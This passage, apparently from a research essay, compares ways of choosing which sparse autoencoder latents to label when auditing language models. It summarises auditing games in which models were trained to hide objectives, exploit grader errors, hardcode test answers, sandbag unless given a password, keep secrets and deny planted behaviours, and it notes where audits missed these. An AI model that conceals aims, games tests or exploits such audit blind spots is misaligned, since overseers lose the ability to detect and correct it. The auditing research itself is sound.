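| 15 million | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 29.85 million | 99.5% | practically 100% | 95% |

A sample of 1,000 latents is enough to estimate the share that are explainable to within three percentage points, but it has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of including any of the ten that matter for safety.

A sample that contains no worrying latents is also weak reassurance. If a share p of the dictionary is worrying, a random sample of n latents will contain none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5 percent chance of this is

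p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Finding nothing in 1,000 latents is therefore consistent with a share of up to 0.3 percent, or 90,000 latents in a dictionary of 30 million. To bring the limit down to ten latents, a team would need a clean sample of nearly eight million.

Random sampling finds as much per dollar as full coverage. Either way, a team labels an average of three million latents for each of the ten it finds, which costs about $600 at the 2024 Llama price without scoring. The small sample will probably end long before it finds one. Labeling the latents that a prompt activates can be far more efficient. A 20-token prompt activates at most about 2,000 latents in a cross-layer transcoder, so this approach beats random labeling if more than one prompt in 1,500 activates one of the ten that the team hasn't already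 found. The main dispute is whether auditors can write such prompts.

Full coverage gives all ten latents a label, but an auditor still has to find them. If each label has an 80 percent chance of being clear enough for a search to find it, the search will almost certainly find at least one of the ten but has only an 11 percent chance of finding all ten. If a model reads all 30 million labels and wrongly flags one in 1,000, the auditor also has 30,000 false alarms to check. At 3.6 minutes each, the pace of Transluce's expert, checking them would take 1,800 hours.

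### Latents with no examples

Labeling every latent does not help with one that is never active in the text a team has collected, because the explainer has nothing to describe. If a latent is active on a share f of tokens and the team runs T tokens through the model, the chance of finding no example is about

P(no example) = e^(−fT)

If a latent is active on average once per 100 million tokens, a run of 10 million tokens has about a 90 percent chance (e^(−0.1)) of containing no example of it. By the rule of three, a 95 percent chance of finding at least one example would require about 300 million tokens. Collecting the 40 excerpts that a typical pipeline uses would take about 4 billion.

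Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B in passages of 256 tokens, and 15 percent of the latents in a 131,000-latent dictionary, nearly 20,000, stayed silent. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, only 5 percent were silent. Better-matched text cut the share to 1 percent even with 256-token passages. Most of the silent latents were therefore not broken, and a team that used only the first sample would have left thousands of them without labels.

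Larger dictionaries have more latents that rarely or never activate. *Llama Scope* found that latents activate less often as dictionaries grow, which is expected when the number of active latents per token is fixed. Templeton and colleagues found that 2 percent of latents were dead in their smallest dictionary, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest. *Llama Scope* treats about 10 percent inactive latents over 100,000 tokens as satisfactory, and reports that this group includes both extremely rare features and failures of training. An auditor cannot distinguish the two by inactivity alone.

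Some training methods also discourage very rare latents. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a latent that has not been active for 10 million tokens counts as dead and receives extra training updates meant to revive it. One activation per 10 million tokens is therefore roughly the lowest frequency at which a latent can remain stable, although weak enough updates might allow lower frequencies. A latent that is active once per 100 million tokens might not survive this training in its original form. Labeling every latent would then miss the original feature, as it would miss any concept that has no latent of its own.

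### When nobody thinks to look

When researchers label the latents in a circuit or label latents on request, a prompt or question determines which ones they label, rather than chance. These approaches fail when nobody chooses the right prompt. If a model misbehaves only with users from one company, a prompt about state capitals will not activate the latents responsible. Even with the right prompt, these approaches can miss latents that the prompt suppresses.

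A ranking can also place an important latent near the bottom because the signal used to rank latents measures something other than importance. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of a protein model, filtering by stability discarded four of the five latents that detected functional sites.

These failures are harder to notice than the others because a circuit without the crucial latent looks the same as a complete one. By contrast, a team that labels a random sample can calculate its chance of missing a latent, and a team that tries to label everything ends up with a list of the latents for which it found no examples.

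People who prefer selective labeling answer that auditors can choose text in which a rare latent is active more often. If a latent is active once per 100 million tokens of web text but once per 10,000 tokens of text about explosives, 400,000 tokens about explosives would supply the 40 excerpts, instead of 4 billion tokens of web text. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) applies the same idea to training, using text from one subdomain so that SAEs can learn its rare concepts without growing to billions of latents. It also uses a training objective that, at high settings, balances the learning of common and rare concepts.

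Auditors can also write prompts to bring out a behavior, or compare prompts with and without the suspected trigger. All of these methods require the auditor to have some idea of the danger. They work well for a familiar danger such as explosives, but auditors will not collect text on a topic they have not thought of.

### Auditing games

Auditing games test how much this matters in practice. One group plants a behavior in a model, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high grades by exploiting errors in the grading system, and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

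This is good evidence that audits can find a concealed objective, but it provides little evidence about how to choose latents. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes such audits as tests of whether people can find the root cause of a problem using behavioral probes, data analysis and SAE tools. Success with that combination does not show that latents were necessary, or that labeling the whole dictionary would have worked better than writing a few labels as needed.

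Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a repeat of the game with AI agents in place of the human teams. A single agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13 percent of attempts and tended to fixate on its early guesses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning, but the search covered the training data, not the labels, so an outside auditor without that data could not use it.

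In a successful run, the agent used a feature's label to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed the guess by talking to the model. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may not be representative, despite the precautions it took.

The largest set of games so far comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and opposition to AI regulation. Combining two ways of planting each behavior with two ways of training the model to deny it produced 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

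With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The most effective tools used another model to write many varied prompts or openings, and the best of these raised the rate to 58 percent. To select latents for the SAE tool, the researchers ran 50 general investigation prompts, took the 50 most active latents at each token, and kept only the tokens whose latents seemed to share a theme. This tool made little difference on average for any of the four kinds of training.

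The averages conceal some informative individual cases:

| Planted behavior | What happened |
|---|---|
| Skepticism toward AI regulation | With latents about AI governance and regulation to follow up, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs on one version, compared with 1 of 16 without them. A tool that wrote varied openings for the model's replies led to 15. |
| Faking solutions to impossible coding problems by hardcoding the test answers | The tool showed a latent about input and output formats in competitive programming, but agents went on asking generic questions about puzzles. |
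| Giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers | No tool that used the model's internals helped. When the model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users from Anthropic, and the agent succeeded in 15 and 14 of 16 runs on two versions. |

Supporters of full coverage worry about misses like the last case. The behavior depended on who the user was, and general prompts gave the agent no reason to ask about that. A search through labels might have found a latent about Anthropic staff, but the auditor would have needed a reason to find it suspicious. The coding case shows that even a relevant label may not be enough. These results support the reply that better prompts find more, but they only weakly support labeling latents of any kind, since the most effective tools used no latents.

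The games may also be easier than real audits. Each behavior came from brief, narrow training, as in OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, so it may stand out more than one that developed gradually.

### When the warning latent is not near the top

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes another game, this one about sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is during a test. A red team prepared five models. Two performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators. A blue team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging, and it classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

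The blue team did not use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. After the game, the researchers tried existing SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B, the model the red team had used to make both sandbaggers. Some of the most active latents on the tests were about programming errors, hedging and refusal, which might have raised suspicion.

One latent that seemed especially relevant was labeled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information." In one of the sandbagging models, it was more active on the tests than on ordinary chat. It was not among the most active latents, so a team that labeled only those would have missed it. A search for "incorrect information" in a fully labeled dictionary would have returned it. This is the clearest point in favor of full coverage from any of these games.

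The result is still modest. The researchers already knew which models were sandbagging, and the latent's activity was only weakly related to the amount of sandbagging. They could tell the activity was unusual only by comparing it with the original Llama and with the same model after it had received the password, and the blue team had neither. A similar search could also have wrongly flagged a model that wasn't sandbagging. In ordinary Llama, the most active latent on the tests was about explaining why it could not fulfill an unethical request, although Llama refused nothing. Taylor and colleagues remain divided on whether SAEs would have helped.

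One way to bring such latents up is to rank them by a score that favors infrequent ones. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, used

score = (average activation at chosen tokens) × log(1/d)

where d is the latent's activation frequency. A latent that is active on one token in a million gets three times the weight of an equally strong latent that is active on one in a hundred. The researchers trained models to keep a secret, such as a particular word, a coded instruction or the user's gender, and gave the labels of the highest-scoring latents to a smaller model that had to guess it.

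The labels improved the guesses in most of the tests. Latents from the original model, which had no secret, generally did not help, so the improvement came from the secret and not from the method. But simply writing the start of the model's answer, with words such as "My secret is", worked better. The guesser then succeeded more than 90 percent of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender.

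Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without representing the secret internally. The relevant latents may then be inactive, in which case no ranking of active latents can find them. Searching the whole dictionary would avoid this problem, but it would return a latent for "gold" among latents for thousands of other words, with nothing to mark it as the secret.

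In the most successful recent audit, a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic openly, and did not accuse either of two harmless models (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). This is encouraging for crude problems, but five models are too few to estimate a miss rate, and a model that conceals its aims is harder to catch.

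### Planting rare features on purpose

None of these results compares a fully labeled, searchable dictionary with the cheaper ways of choosing latents. An experiment could do so by planting features whose frequency the researchers know, giving each approach the same budget, and counting how many it finds. The measure would be recall, the share of planted features found, per dollar. Recall is roughly a product of four shares:

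recall = D × S × L × U

D is the share of planted features that get a latent of their own in the dictionary. S is the share of those latents that the approach selects and has examples for. L is the share of selected latents whose labels are recognizable, and U is the share of recognizable labels that lead the auditor to the right conclusion. Recall is the product of the four shares, and the approaches differ mainly in S. With invented values of 0.6 for D, 0.9 for S, 0.8 for L and 0.5 for U, recall is 22 percent. Increasing S to 1 would raise recall only to 24 percent, while increasing U to 0.9 would raise it to 39 percent. The experiment should measure each share separately, so that a poor dictionary does not lower the score of a good labeling method.

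Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured D with artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They created 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built artificial activations by adding up about 20 at a time. Some directions appeared in about 6 percent of the activations and others in only about three in a million. They trained SAEs of four designs, all of exactly the right size, and counted how many directions each recovered. All four designs captured about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions and the fourth recovered 43 percent. In each case, the recovered directions were almost entirely the most frequent ones.

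If real dictionaries behave like this, most rare features have no latent to label, and the choice of labeling approach matters much less than the quality of the dictionary. But the artificial case may be too harsh, because it packs 32 directions into every dimension. When all the directions were equally frequent, the best design recovered 99.9 percent of them, so the uneven frequencies probably cause much of the difficulty.

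*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a more realistic version. It has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions, and some can appear only together with a broader one, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Training an SAE on 200 million examples takes 15 to 20 minutes on one powerful graphics card, and none of the designs tested recovered all the features. However, the rarest feature appears in about one example in 2,000, which is too common for this purpose. A feature that appeared once in 100 million examples would turn up about twice during training, so a test of very rare features would need far more data.

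Researchers should also report results separately for each frequency range, because an average over all features could hide a failure on the rarest ones. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) tests a new training method this way, sorting planted features into five groups by frequency and reporting how many the SAE recovers in each. The new method did better than the established designs in every group, including the rarest, though this breakdown comes from a single training run.

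Artificial activations don't come from text, so nobody can label the resulting latents. To measure the other three shares, researchers would have to plant behaviors in a real language model, as Sheshadri and colleagues did in *AuditBench*, but with triggers that occur at known rates, such as once in ten thousand, once in a million and once in 100 million tokens. They should also train the dictionary after planting the behaviors, because a dictionary trained before a feature existed is unlikely to have a latent for it. *AuditBench* used SAEs that others had trained on the original Llama.

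One group of auditors would then receive a dictionary with every latent labeled, and each of the other groups would receive a random sample, attribution graphs, a ranking, or labels on request. The budget should include the auditors' time, since following up on labels costs more than writing them. Testing harmless models with odd habits, like those in the sandbagging game, would show how often each approach leads to a false alarm.

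The experiment would need to be much larger than *AuditBench*, which has 14 behaviors. If an approach finds half of 25 planted features, the 95 percent margin of error on its recall is about 20 percentage points, so even a large difference between approaches could be due to chance. With 100 features in each frequency range, the margin is about 10 points.

Half the auditors in each group should also get a hint about the subject of the planted behavior. With a hint, auditors using prompts and targeted text should find most of what they would find with a complete set of labels, at a much lower cost. If the argument for full coverage is right, auditors without a hint should do clearly better when they have the complete set. If they do not, labeling every latent in advance adds little to a safety audit beyond what a good set of prompts provides.
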